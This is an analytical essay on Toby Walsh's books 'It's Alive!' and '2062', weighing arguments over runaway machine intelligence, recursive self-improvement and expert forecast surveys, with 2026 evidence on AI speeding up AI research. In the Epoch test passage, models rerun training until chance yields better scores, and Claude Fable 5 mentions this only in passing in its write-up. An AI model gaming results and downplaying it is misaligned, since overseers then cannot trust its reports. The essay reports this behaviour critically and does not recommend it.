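# Toby Walsh's It's Alive! (Android Dreams) and 2062: The World That AI Made

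## The two books and how reviewers received them

Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, wrote *It's Alive!* (2017) and *2062: The World That AI Made* (2018) for general readers. In the first book, he explains where AI came from, what it could and could not do in 2017, and what he expects of it by 2050. In the second, he asks what will become of people once machines think as well as humans do, which he expects around 2062. He wrote both during a public argument over whether such machines might run out of control and wipe us out. He argued that they probably won't, but that governments should regulate AI anyway and ban killer robots now.

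Walsh made that argument as an AI researcher. He studies automated reasoning, especially constraint programming (getting a computer to find values that satisfy a long list of conditions), and social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. He also campaigns against autonomous weapons, or killer robots, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. In 2015 he helped release an open letter against them that drew more than 20,000 signatures.

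### The argument Walsh joined

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and described the first such machine as the last invention people need ever make, on the condition that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, quotes the passage but ends the quotation just before that condition. The blurb for the American edition of his first book, on the Simon & Schuster site (2018), uses Good's phrase as a promise that AI could be "the last invention human beings will ever need to make" if we plan well.

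Good's intelligence explosion is better known as the technological singularity, the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, soon far exceeding ours. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later predicted that the singularity would come in about 2045, and he looked forward to it.

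In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that runaway machine intelligence poses an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. In this debate, a superintelligence is a machine much more capable than the best humans in practically every field. That December, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself ever faster while humans, limited by slow biological evolution, "would be superseded". Elon Musk, Bill Gates and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak issued similar warnings.

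Plenty of people in the field thought this was silly. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) quotes a panel that the main American AI society convened in 2009, which reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". The psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Six weeks later Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that some experts were worried. Etzioni later apologised for including a quotation in his article that compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

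### One book with three titles

Walsh's first book has three titles. In Australia it is called *It's Alive!: Artificial Intelligence from the Logic Piano to Killer Robots* (the logic piano was a Victorian machine with a keyboard, for working out logical deductions). Hurst published it in Britain as *Android Dreams* in September 2017, and Prometheus published it in the United States as *Machines That Think* in February 2018.

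Walsh divides *It's Alive* into past, present and future, according to the contents page of the German edition. Two chapters on the past cover the dream of AI and the problem of how to measure it. Three on the present cover AI today, its limits and its consequences. Two on the future cover technological change and ten predictions for 2050. The chapters on the present fill more than half the book, so most of it describes what AI could and could not do in 2017. The predictions take up about twenty pages, although Hurst emphasizes them in its blurb.

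In this middle part, Walsh groups AI researchers by their goals. According to Portland Book Review, "learners" want computers to acquire new knowledge the way people do, "reasoners" want to give computers rules of thought, "roboticists" want machines that perceive and act in the world, and "linguists" work on text and speech. Walsh also points out weaknesses, such as how much data a learning program needs to master a single task.

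### *2062* and homo digitalis

*2062* picks up where the first book stops. In the German edition, Walsh (2019) promises to follow humanity through the century or two after thinking machines arrive, and to write about people rather than technology. The year in the title comes from his survey asking experts when to expect human-level machine intelligence, defined as a computer that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

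*2062* (Walsh, 2018) has eleven chapters. The first is "Homo Digitalis" and the second is "The End of Us". The next eight cover the ends of consciousness, work, war, human values, equality, privacy, politics and the West, and the last is titled "The End". "The End of Us" is by far the longest, at 54 pages in the German edition, while the chapter on the West has 14.

Homo digitalis is Walsh's name for the digital successor of homo sapiens. Although he has a reputation for calming people down, he writes that we will soon be replaced and that almost every trace of us will vanish from the earth, as almost every trace of the Neanderthals has. He suspects the Neanderthals lost because homo sapiens had complex language, which let people pass on what they learned. Computers, he argues, have something better than language, which he calls co-learning. A human teacher has to turn thoughts into words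 that the pupil then turns back into thoughts, whereas a computer can send a copy of its code, which runs immediately and never degrades. When one Tesla has learned to avoid a shopping trolley rolling across a car park, every other Tesla can soon do it too.

Later in the chapter, *2062* lists further advantages of computers over humans. Computers can add memory, while the birth canal limits the size of our heads. Silicon runs at 5 gigahertz, and the brain at less than 100 hertz. The brain uses about 20 watts, while a laptop can draw 60 and pass heavier work to the cloud. Computers don't sleep or forget. Walsh adds that a program can rewrite its own code to perform better and then share the improvement with other machines, which gives homo digitalis a lead we can never make up. This sounds much like Good's intelligence explosion, but Walsh denies that it is one, mainly because getting better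 at a task is different from getting better at learning.

Whether Walsh thinks humans will die out depends on what homo digitalis is, and he describes it in more than one way. In *2062*, Walsh (2018) calls it "our child". In a passage that Dhanishta Shah quotes in her review, Booked For Life's *2062*, he hopes that the machines will "augment and extend us" rather than replace us. Joseph Jude, who reviewed the book for the Indian newspaper the Tribune, took homo digitalis to be a hybrid, living partly in our brains and partly in digital space. If Jude is right, nobody has to die for homo digitalis to take over. But the Neanderthals went extinct rather than being augmented, and if the comparison with them holds, Walsh's "replaced" is hard to distinguish from Hawking's "superseded".

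Walsh's stated position is clearer than his imagery. He thinks machines will probably become more intelligent than we are, and in 2016 he estimated that this would take 30 or 40 years. He thinks their intelligence probably won't then grow exponentially out of control, and that they are very unlikely to exterminate us. In his view, AI is already damaging society, and most of the dangers he describes require only what he calls "the stupid AI we have today".

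### What the reviewers made of them

Reviewers liked the first book, mostly for its clarity and tone. Chris Saliba, reviewing *It's Alive!* for the Australian trade magazine Books+Publishing, called it "a nuanced and thoughtful handbook" and welcomed its non-technical language. Maria Temming, in Science News' *‘Machines That Think’ predicts the future of artificial intelligence*, praised the conversational style and the endnotes, and noted Walsh's unapologetic love of puns. She also quoted his passage on "Schwarzenegger's law", his name for the exponential growth he expects in what autonomous weapons can do. The San Francisco Book Review found *Machines That Think* (2018) reassuring, writing that AI is "farther away from taking over than you might expect".

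Donald Clark gave the warmest review. In *Is there one book you'd recommend as an introduction to AI?* (2017), a post on his blog Donald Clark Plan B, he chose Walsh's. He found Walsh "neither too utopian nor dystopian", and thought Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was "dense and needed a good edit". He especially enjoyed Walsh's rebuttal of a well-known Oxford estimate that 47% of jobs are at risk from AI. Walsh goes through the jobs one type at a time and explains why robots will not replace hairdressers soon.

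Hurst also quotes praise from the Financial Times and the New Statesman, and endorsements from Peter Norvig of Google and Oren Etzioni. A year earlier, Etzioni had told the public that experts were not worried about superintelligence, and people who already thought Bostrom was exaggerating had good reason to like this book. Saliba, Temming and Clark all praise Walsh's judgement, but none examines his reasons for doubting that there would be runaway growth in machine intelligence, so their approval is weak evidence that his doubts were right.

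*2062* confused people more. Shah wrote that "perhaps the most reassuring thing" in it was that humans are still in control, and Mal Warwick called it "refreshingly well balanced" on his site, Mal Warwick on Books. But the introduction to DW's interview with Walsh, *Artificial intelligence* (2019), calls it a "dystopic vision", and The Week's *Bollywood will start using digital actors predicts AI researcher* (2019) describes 2062 as the year when thinking machines "will be ready to take on the ...". Walsh told DW that he had wanted people to worry less about machines rising up and more about the decisions we already hand to machines that may be racist or sexist. The darker reading is understandable, because the book opens with the disappearance of the human species.

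Joseph Jude, reviewing *2062* for the Tribune, made the most specific criticism. He found the book's picture of the future realistic but its remedies poor, because Walsh relies mainly on government regulation. Jude wrote that international rules did not stop brutal regimes from getting chemical weapons and using them on their own citizens, and that determined non-state groups will get autonomous weapons too. He also wanted governments to regulate the uses of AI, such as lending or policing, rather than the collection and processing of data. Walsh, by contrast, had told DW that the European Union's data protection law, which regulates data collection and processing, was a good beginning.

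Seven years after *2062*, André Dao made nearly the opposite complaint in *A worse world* (2025), his review of Walsh's later book *The Shortest History of AI* for the Australian Book Review. He called the book "immensely readable" as an introduction to the technology, but said it begins and ends with "a sermon against panic". He thinks its optimism rests on "a pervasive technological solutionism", the habit of treating political problems as engineering problems. Walsh assures readers that harder work can fix the sexism that language models pick up from their training text. He says a chatbot that treats traumatised asylum seekers, for lack of human therapists, is perhaps better than nothing. Dao also faults Walsh for showing little interest in the corporations that own the technology.

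Walsh's DW interview supports both the complaint that he trusts governments too much and the complaint that he trusts engineers too much. He said that "Politics have completely failed us" and that technical fixes were the only hope left for problems like climate change. A few answers later, he said that we need governments to regulate technology companies as they had regulated oil and tobacco. Dao's charge fits the earlier books less well, because *2062* has whole chapters on equality and politics, and Warwick lists the concentration of wealth in large technology companies among the dangers Walsh describes in it.

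### Who called him a sceptic

None of these reviewers called Walsh a sceptic about existential risk, though they passed on his reassurance about it. Warwick came closest when he described Walsh as "profoundly skeptical", but he was referring to Kurzweil's singularity. On extinction, Warwick reported only that Walsh rates the odds as "virtually nil" (Warwick's wording). He also wrote that Walsh is not certain computers will ever become more than human, although the review begins by quoting Walsh's prediction of machines "superior to us". On this subject, Jude said only that Walsh was "debunking" the singularity.

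Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who believes the danger is grave, implies the label in his 2021 survey of objections to that belief. Near the end, he lists some objections that he leaves for future work, including "Speed alone does not bring increased intelligence", for which he cites Walsh's article on the singularity. The same list includes "AI risk is science fiction". Walsh's point does not belong with that one, because he was arguing against exponential growth, not against danger in general, and he ended the article by urging people to start planning for what AI will do to work and war.

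*AI Risk Skepticism*, a follow-up survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), separates denialists, who dismiss the dangers altogether, from sceptics, who accept that AI carries some risk but doubt how large it is. By that definition, Walsh is a sceptic. The term is not quite neutral, however, because the survey sorts sceptical arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". The first mistake it discusses is the belief that superintelligence is so far away, perhaps centuries, that nobody needs to prepare. Walsh doesn't make this mistake, since he expected superhuman machines within the lifetime of many of his readers.

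The two camps also disagreed less than the insults suggested. The Future of Life Institute's *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* describes how the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed researchers' statements about AI risk in 2015. Sceptics kept repeating that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic. Alexander agreed with both points and said that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too.

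*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports that hardly any scholarly work sets out the sceptical case systematically, so it takes its arguments from the popular media. Walsh's article and two books do give reasons that his opponents can check.

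## Whether machine intelligence would run away

Walsh argued against a runaway in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, and both books restate the argument for general readers. He thinks we may get superhuman machines without the exponential growth Good described, but have to "program much of this painfully ourselves".

Walsh distinguishes exponential growth from growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. The curve 1/(1 − t) goes to infinity as t approaches 1, while 2^t only keeps doubling, and many believers in the singularity claim only the doubling. He also points out that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on how it is measured, because exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. He then assumes that some reasonable scale exists and moves on to six arguments. Mal Warwick on Books counts ten in *2062*.

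Yampolskiy answered Walsh's six objections a year later. He had published nearly the same objections himself in 2015, and he thanks Walsh for encouraging the reply, but he concludes that machine intelligence is more likely to run away than Walsh thinks.

### Fast dogs and clever humans

People who expect a singularity often point out that silicon is much faster than neurons. Walsh replies that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. In the extract from *2062* that Scroll.in published, he says the dog would still dream of squirrels and sticks, but faster.

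Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, objects that nobody has run the experiment. He thinks a dog might learn to play decent chess if it had thousands of years of training, because its brain is a neural network much like ours. This is a stretch, as he half admits. His better example is the Intel 286, an early processor that is too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if it ran faster. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, add that machines might also use better concepts than ours, so that their thinking would be better as well as faster.

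The bigger problem with the dog comparison is that Good's story starts with a machine as clever as the people who design machines. Everitt and colleagues cite Bostrom's suggestion that such a machine might think up to a million times faster than a human, or more than 2,700 years of thinking in a day. Walsh is right that speed wouldn't make the machine any cleverer. But a fast researcher can finish before a slow one without being cleverer, at least when the work is mostly thinking and doesn't have to wait for experiments.

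In his second argument, the "anthropocentric" one, Walsh asks why human intelligence should be the tipping point, and whether that means the intelligence of the average human or of the smartest who ever lived. If the answer is that only humans can build intelligent machines, he says, this assumes the conclusion that we are clever enough to build a machine that can take over the job. In *2062* he adds that the tipping point could be so far above human intelligence that we could never build a machine that reaches it.

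Yampolskiy replies that the human level is special because, according to the Church–Turing thesis, a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a universal computer can. But every laptop is also a universal computer, as Walsh explains in *2062*, and no laptop has developed runaway intelligence, so being able to compute whatever a universal computer can is not enough to make the human level special.

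A simpler reply is that the human level matters because humans currently do the AI research. A machine that matched the average person would change little, while one that matched a good AI researcher would add to the number of AI researchers. So the threshold is the ability to do AI research, which machines might master well before or well after most other jobs.

### Being good at a task and being good at improving

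Walsh calls his third argument, about "meta-intelligence", one of the strongest. The philosopher David Chalmers had written that once machine learning produces a human-level AI, we will probably soon improve the learning algorithm and get something better. Walsh questions why this would happen soon, since being able to do a task well is different from being able to get better at learning tasks. His example in *2062* is Deep Speech 2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu that transcribes Mandarin better than people do. It still takes as long to learn Mandarin as it always did, and its skill at transcription has not improved its learning algorithm. In the 2016 paper he wrote that deep learning algorithms "have not improved themselves", and that people had made every improvement through hard thought.

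Walsh also uses humans as evidence, though not consistently. In 2016 he argued that learning to learn is hard, because human IQ scores have risen only slowly over a century. In *2062* he contrasts humans, who become better at learning as they learn, with Deep Speech 2, which does not. Either way, humans are a poor guide to what software can do, because we can't edit our own brains.

Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligence would, by definition, beat people at everything, including improving AI. He concedes that nobody knows whether intelligence can keep improving like this, and calls the objection "probably the strongest" of the six. Everitt and colleagues call Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive", but they combine this one with the next three in a single item and describe no direct counterargument to it.

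Yampolskiy's definition weakens Walsh's argument more than Yampolskiy recognizes. Walsh predicts superhuman machines. If they are also superhuman at AI research, his distinction fails, because improving AI is then the task they are good at. Otherwise, he needs to explain why AI research would be the one exception. Deep Speech 2 doesn't provide that explanation, because Baidu built it to transcribe speech.

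It remains possible that a machine would be excellent at AI research and still make slow progress, because the research is hard. Chalmers's argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next machine. Yampolskiy reports the thesis but doesn't defend it. Its truth depends on whether the gains in design ability run out.

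### Whether the gains run out

Walsh thinks AI systems tend to improve quickly at first, while there are easy gains to make, and then get stuck. He adds that a machine could improve itself forever without getting far. Suppose a machine starts at level 1 and its first redesign adds 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on. Its level rises to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, reaches about 1.999 after ten redesigns, and never passes 2.

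Walsh's sum is correct, but the low ceiling comes from the numbers he picked. If each gain is a fixed fraction r of the one before, the gains add up to the first gain divided by (1 − r). Starting from an intelligence of 1, a first gain of 1/2 with r = 1/2 gives a total gain of 1, so the machine's intelligence doubles. With r = 0.99, the total gain is 50, and the machine levels off at 51 times its starting intelligence. Returns still diminish in that case, but the ceiling is too high to be reassuring.

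Yampolskiy replies with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose terms keep shrinking while their sum grows without limit. Shrinking gains therefore don't have to add up to something finite, so Walsh's bound isn't a general law. But the series grows so slowly that its sum takes 12,367 terms to pass ten times the first term, and more than 272 million to pass twenty times. At one redesign a week, a machine on this path would need nearly 240 years to become ten times as intelligent, which is far too slow to count as an explosion even though its growth has no limit.

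An explosion in Walsh's sense requires each redesign to increase the machine's intelligence by a roughly constant fraction, and the redesigns must not take longer and longer. If each redesign adds 10%, the machine passes ten times its starting intelligence after 25 redesigns.

| Gain from each redesign (starting level 1) | Level after 10 | Level after 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the previous gain, first gain 1/2 (Walsh) | 1.999 | 2.000 | 2 |
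| 99% of the previous gain, first gain 1/2 | 5.8 | 32.7 | 51 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on (Yampolskiy) | 3.0 | 5.2 | none |
| 10% of the current level | 2.6 | 13,781 | none |

After ten redesigns, the explosive machine is behind Yampolskiy's slow one, so you can't tell from a short record of progress which kind of machine you have.

Faster redesigns could also produce a runaway. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years, and even gains that shrink like the terms of the harmonic series would add up to infinity in that time. But the 26th redesign would have to take about a second, and nobody trains a model that quickly. In practice, a runaway depends on whether better AI speeds up AI research by more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. Yampolskiy comes close to saying this when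 he suggests that an improving system might make more valuable discoveries as it goes. He then says it is "just as possible" that returns won't diminish, but offers no support for the even odds.

Walsh has some support. He cites Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder, who argued that a "complexity brake" slows science down because each deeper layer of understanding requires more specialised knowledge. Everitt and colleagues mention Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, who found that an S-shaped curve fitted Kurzweil's kind of data better than an exponential one, though the two look alike early on. Rising spending can also hide diminishing returns, because if progress holds steady while spending multiplies, each dollar buys less. In a recent article for the Big Issue, Walsh puts investment in AI at over $1 billion a day, a quarter of the world's research and development budget.

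### Physical limits and unsolvable problems

The last two arguments are weaker. Walsh says that intelligence may have limits, as speed does, and that they might not be far above us. Yampolskiy replies that they might be so far above us that we would never notice them. Neither knows, but Walsh's own figures in *2062* for the speed of silicon and of the brain differ by a factor of 50 million. Speed isn't intelligence, but a gap that large suggests machines have a lot of room to surpass us. In mathematics, at least, the limit is above the level of unaided human experts. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The next day it was certified as correct by the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026)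 lists the release among several AI developments from a single week.

The argument from computational complexity is that some problems can't be solved by any computer, however good. For example, no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever stop running. Other problems are solvable in principle but would take too long even with exponentially improving hardware. Walsh grants that AI mostly relies on shortcuts that work well enough, but says that these have limits too. Yampolskiy replies that a machine doesn't have to solve unsolvable problems to be superintelligent. This seems right, since humans can't solve them either and still built computers. He also suggests that quantum computers would avoid such limits, but the unsolvable problems remain unsolvable on a quantum computer.

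AI may since have overturned one of the assumptions about which problems are hard. The exponential time hypothesis holds that, in the worst case, the time needed to solve a standard family of logic puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of its models had disproved it, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Even if they are right, this barely affects Walsh's argument, because the puzzles may still take far too long at large sizes and undecidable problems remain undecidable. It would show that experts can mistake their own lack of ideas for a real limit, which would be a reason to be wary of anyone who says where the limits are. A month later the same two companies posted rival proofs that VP is not VNP, as Bauschard reports. Those proofs support Walsh on limits, since they confirm a 47-year-old conjecture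 that certain algebraic calculations really are hard.

### Machines that share what they learn

*2062* contains a good argument against Walsh's position. In the chapter on co-learning, Walsh writes that how fast homo digitalis spreads will surprise us. He describes programs that improve their own code and share the result, and comments, "It's that simple!" (in the German edition, "So einfach ist das!"). But elsewhere in the book he says that we have not yet built any self-improving machines and may never do so.

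Strictly speaking, Walsh can consistently hold both views, because copying brings every machine up to the level of the best one but doesn't improve the best one. Once every Tesla can avoid a shopping trolley, sharing that lesson again adds nothing.

Holding both becomes harder when the skill is AI research. A human researcher takes decades to raise and train. If one program learned to do the job, its owner could run as many thousands of copies as the supply of chips allowed the same day, all working on the next program. Walsh's argument that progress will be slow relies on improvements being "hard won" by human thought, which is scarce because nobody can copy it. The ability to copy a researcher counts against his conclusion, although copying has diminishing returns of its own, since a thousand copies will tend to have the same ideas. Yampolskiy ends his reply with a list of advantages that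 might let AI improve itself: software can work without a break, and people can copy it, edit it and give it more hardware. Walsh published nearly the same list a year later to explain why homo digitalis will replace us.

### What had happened by late 2026

In *2062* Walsh remarks that believers in the singularity are, "tellingly", usually futurists or philosophers rather than AI researchers. That is out of date. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, as Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported. Doubters remain, among them the futurist and novelist Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*

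His remark that people had made every improvement themselves has also aged badly. Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged, according to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. More code doesn't necessarily mean more research. Kwa (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He infers that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, provided the new code is as good as the old, but notes that some of his colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI models, disagree.

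The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing people and reviewing internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on a combined benchmark index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, though the data would also fit anything from 1.5 to 2.8 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

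That is strong evidence against the idea that AI contributes nothing to its own improvement. It is less clear how far it supports an intelligence explosion. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR counts models from all developers. It also depends on a benchmark index, so Walsh's old quibble applies, and a different scale could give a different number. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. He also says that Anthropic commissioned the report, though according to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment beyond free use of the models.

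A single doubling of speed gives a steeper straight line, not endless acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but Walsh disputes that it will. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), stresses METR's finding of no visible bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns to stop further acceleration. This finding counts against Walsh, but it covers about a year, and an explosion and a slowdown can look much the same over a few generations of models.

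*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of something closer to what Walsh had in mind. Epoch asked two models to invent a new training technique, alone and without internet access, with 3,000 hours of processor time each. It compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The technique from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% once Epoch allowed for how much the technique slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. The technique from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 brought no improvement.

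Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training did better but still fell short, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

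The two findings fit together if AI speeds up researchers who still choose the ideas and check the results. In that case, Walsh is right that people still do the hard part, but wrong to expect this to keep research slow. Human involvement does limit the speedup, because if people must do a fifth of the work at their old speed, research as a whole can go at most five times as fast, however fast the machines do the rest.

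Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. In 2026 it was a company, with its staff, chips and models. No program was rewriting itself unaided, so Walsh's sentence about algorithms still holds if read literally, but that offers little reassurance. Everitt and colleagues report that the researcher Eric Drexler has suggested an increasingly automated research process could become superhumanly intelligent even if no single machine in it pursued its own goals.

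### What would settle it

A useful test of Walsh's claim that the gains run out is whether each generation of AI speeds up research more than the last. He is wrong if AI makes research twice as fast, the models that come out of that research make it four times as fast, and the next ones eight times, without a matching rise in chips and staff. If the speed-up stays near two while AI takes over more and more of the work, he is right, although superhuman machines would still arrive sooner than he expected.

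METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that could be turned into such a measurement. METR gave people eight hours to speed up a training script and randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one engineering task with a clear score, and it compared a new model with an older one rather than with no AI. Repeating it with each new generation of models, on work that includes choosing what to try, would show whether the multiplier was growing or shrinking.

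Epoch also plans to repeat its test. If a model regularly invented methods as good as the best human ones, without anyone checking its claims, that would remove most of what is left of the meta-intelligence argument. It would also help if Anthropic let outsiders publish the evidence it redacted. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

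## The forecasts for 2050 and 2062

Walsh expects machines to match human intelligence, even if machine intelligence never undergoes runaway growth. The year 2062 comes from a survey that was mostly about jobs.

### Where the year comes from

In January and February 2017, Walsh surveyed three groups for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017): 200 people who had published at one of two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. The readers followed a link from an article about a program that had beaten top poker players.

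Walsh wanted to check Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 Oxford estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk. Their estimate started from a list of 70 occupations, of which a small group of economists and machine learning researchers labelled 37 as at risk within two decades. Frey and Osborne then trained a program on the 70 labels and had it classify 702 occupations, so any mistakes in the labels would affect its other classifications. Walsh gave the same 70 occupations to his much larger groups. In his last question, he asked when the chance of human-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

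| Median answer | AI experts | Robotics experts | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% chance | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% chance | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |
| Occupations at risk, out of 70 | 33 | 29 | 37 |

The experts were more cautious than the readers, but they still thought 41% to 47% of the occupations were at risk. The readers' median of 37 equals Frey and Osborne's count, but the match is less impressive because the readers had just read about Frey and Osborne's report in the article that led them to the survey.

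None of these medians is 2062. Walsh explained the year in BETA's *How will artificial intelligence shape our future?* (2020), a podcast by the Australian government's behavioural economics team. He said that 300 of his colleagues had chosen it, that it was their median estimate, and that 8% had answered "never". So he seems to have pooled the two expert groups. The average of 2061 and 2065, weighted by group size, is 2062.3. The same calculation for the 90% question gives 2112, the year Mal Warwick on Books quotes from the book *2062*.

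DW gives a different reason for the choice of year. In 2062, Walsh's daughter will be as old as he was when he wrote the book. Both reasons could be true, since the survey would have supported many other years.

### What the survey can show

Walsh got the year 2062 by interpolating between survey answers. Respondents had to choose from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never". Walsh drew a line between the share of experts who chose 2050 or earlier and the share who chose 2075 or earlier, and took the year where it crossed one half.

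If, for example, 39% had chosen 2050 or earlier and another 25% had chosen 2075, that line would rise from 39% to 64% over 25 years and cross 50% in 2061. With 41% in place of 39%, it would cross in 2059. The method also assumes that everyone who chose 2075 expected a year between 2050 and 2075. Someone who expected 2080 would probably have chosen 2075 too, because it was the nearest date offered. If everyone picked the nearest date, the median in the first example would be around 2073.

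The 2112 date for a 90% chance is even less reliable, because Walsh had to interpolate between 2100 and "after 2100", which isn't a date, and he doesn't explain what year he used for it. The answers show only that fewer than half of the experts expected a 90% chance by 2100. His remark on the podcast that 92% of his colleagues said "sometime in the next 50 or 100 years" has the same problem, because someone who chose "after 2100" might have meant 2500.

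Walsh asked the experts about machines that can do most jobs, and an even chance of such machines by 2062 is also an even chance that they will take longer. The publicity omitted this uncertainty and described machines that match human intelligence. The blurb of Walsh's *2062* calls 2062 "the year by which we will have built machines as intelligent as us". His university's press text, *Humanity confronts a defining question* (2018), reports that according to the experts the feat "will be achieved in the year 2062", and the subtitle of the German edition calls it the year in which AI will be our equal. Walsh is partly to blame for the confusion, since he told the podcast that the experts had predicted when machines "would be finally as smart as humans".

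### What other surveys found

Walsh modelled his survey on one that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. Their paper on it, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), is a repost. The 170 respondents gave median dates of 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the same three probabilities. Walsh suspected that the sample leaned towards enthusiasts. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with general rather than specialised abilities. The response rate was 64% among delegates to that conference and 31% among everyone contacted. Only 29 respondents were among the 100 most cited AI authors.

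Walsh was right to worry about who answers surveys, but he gives no response rate for his own experts, so readers can't tell whether those who replied were typical either.

Oren Etzioni had the same suspicion about the earlier survey, and in 2016 he polled 80 fellows of the main American AI society. He asked when we would achieve superintelligence, a much higher bar. None said within 10 years, 7.5% said 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni used these answers to argue that experts weren't worried. But "more than 25 years" covers both 2042 and 3000, and somebody who expects superintelligence in 2042 might be very worried.

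A larger 2016 survey, led by Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts, makes the wording look even more important. *When will AI exceed human performance?* asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years, by about 2061. Walsh's AI experts gave the same year for machines that merely match a typical human in most professions, a much easier test that ought to be met sooner. When Grace's team instead asked some respondents when machines could take over every occupation, they put the 50% chance about 120 years away, even though doing every task and doing every job are nearly the same thing. If a change of wording can move the answer by 75 years, 2062 is of little use as a forecast.

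For a while, the forecast dates stayed about the same or moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey, found little overall change, though the people from 2016 who answered again had moved their forecast from 2062 to 2076. After ChatGPT's release, the dates moved earlier. In late 2023, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year before, a similar group had put the 50% date at 2060. The forecast for full automation of all jobs moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. CeSIA's *Expert Opinions*, part of a textbook on AI safety, summarizes the change as a shift of one to five decades.

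Walsh concluded from his survey that the public's expectations might need dampening, because experts put human-level machines more than two decades later than the readers did. This assumes experts are better at predicting when AI will arrive, but an earlier study of past forecasts, *How We're Predicting AI*, found that they aren't. Experts' predictions contradicted one another and were "indistinguishable from non-expert performance". The study also confirmed the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. So far, the readers' forecast of 2039 looks more accurate than the experts' 2061.

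### Forecasts in late 2026

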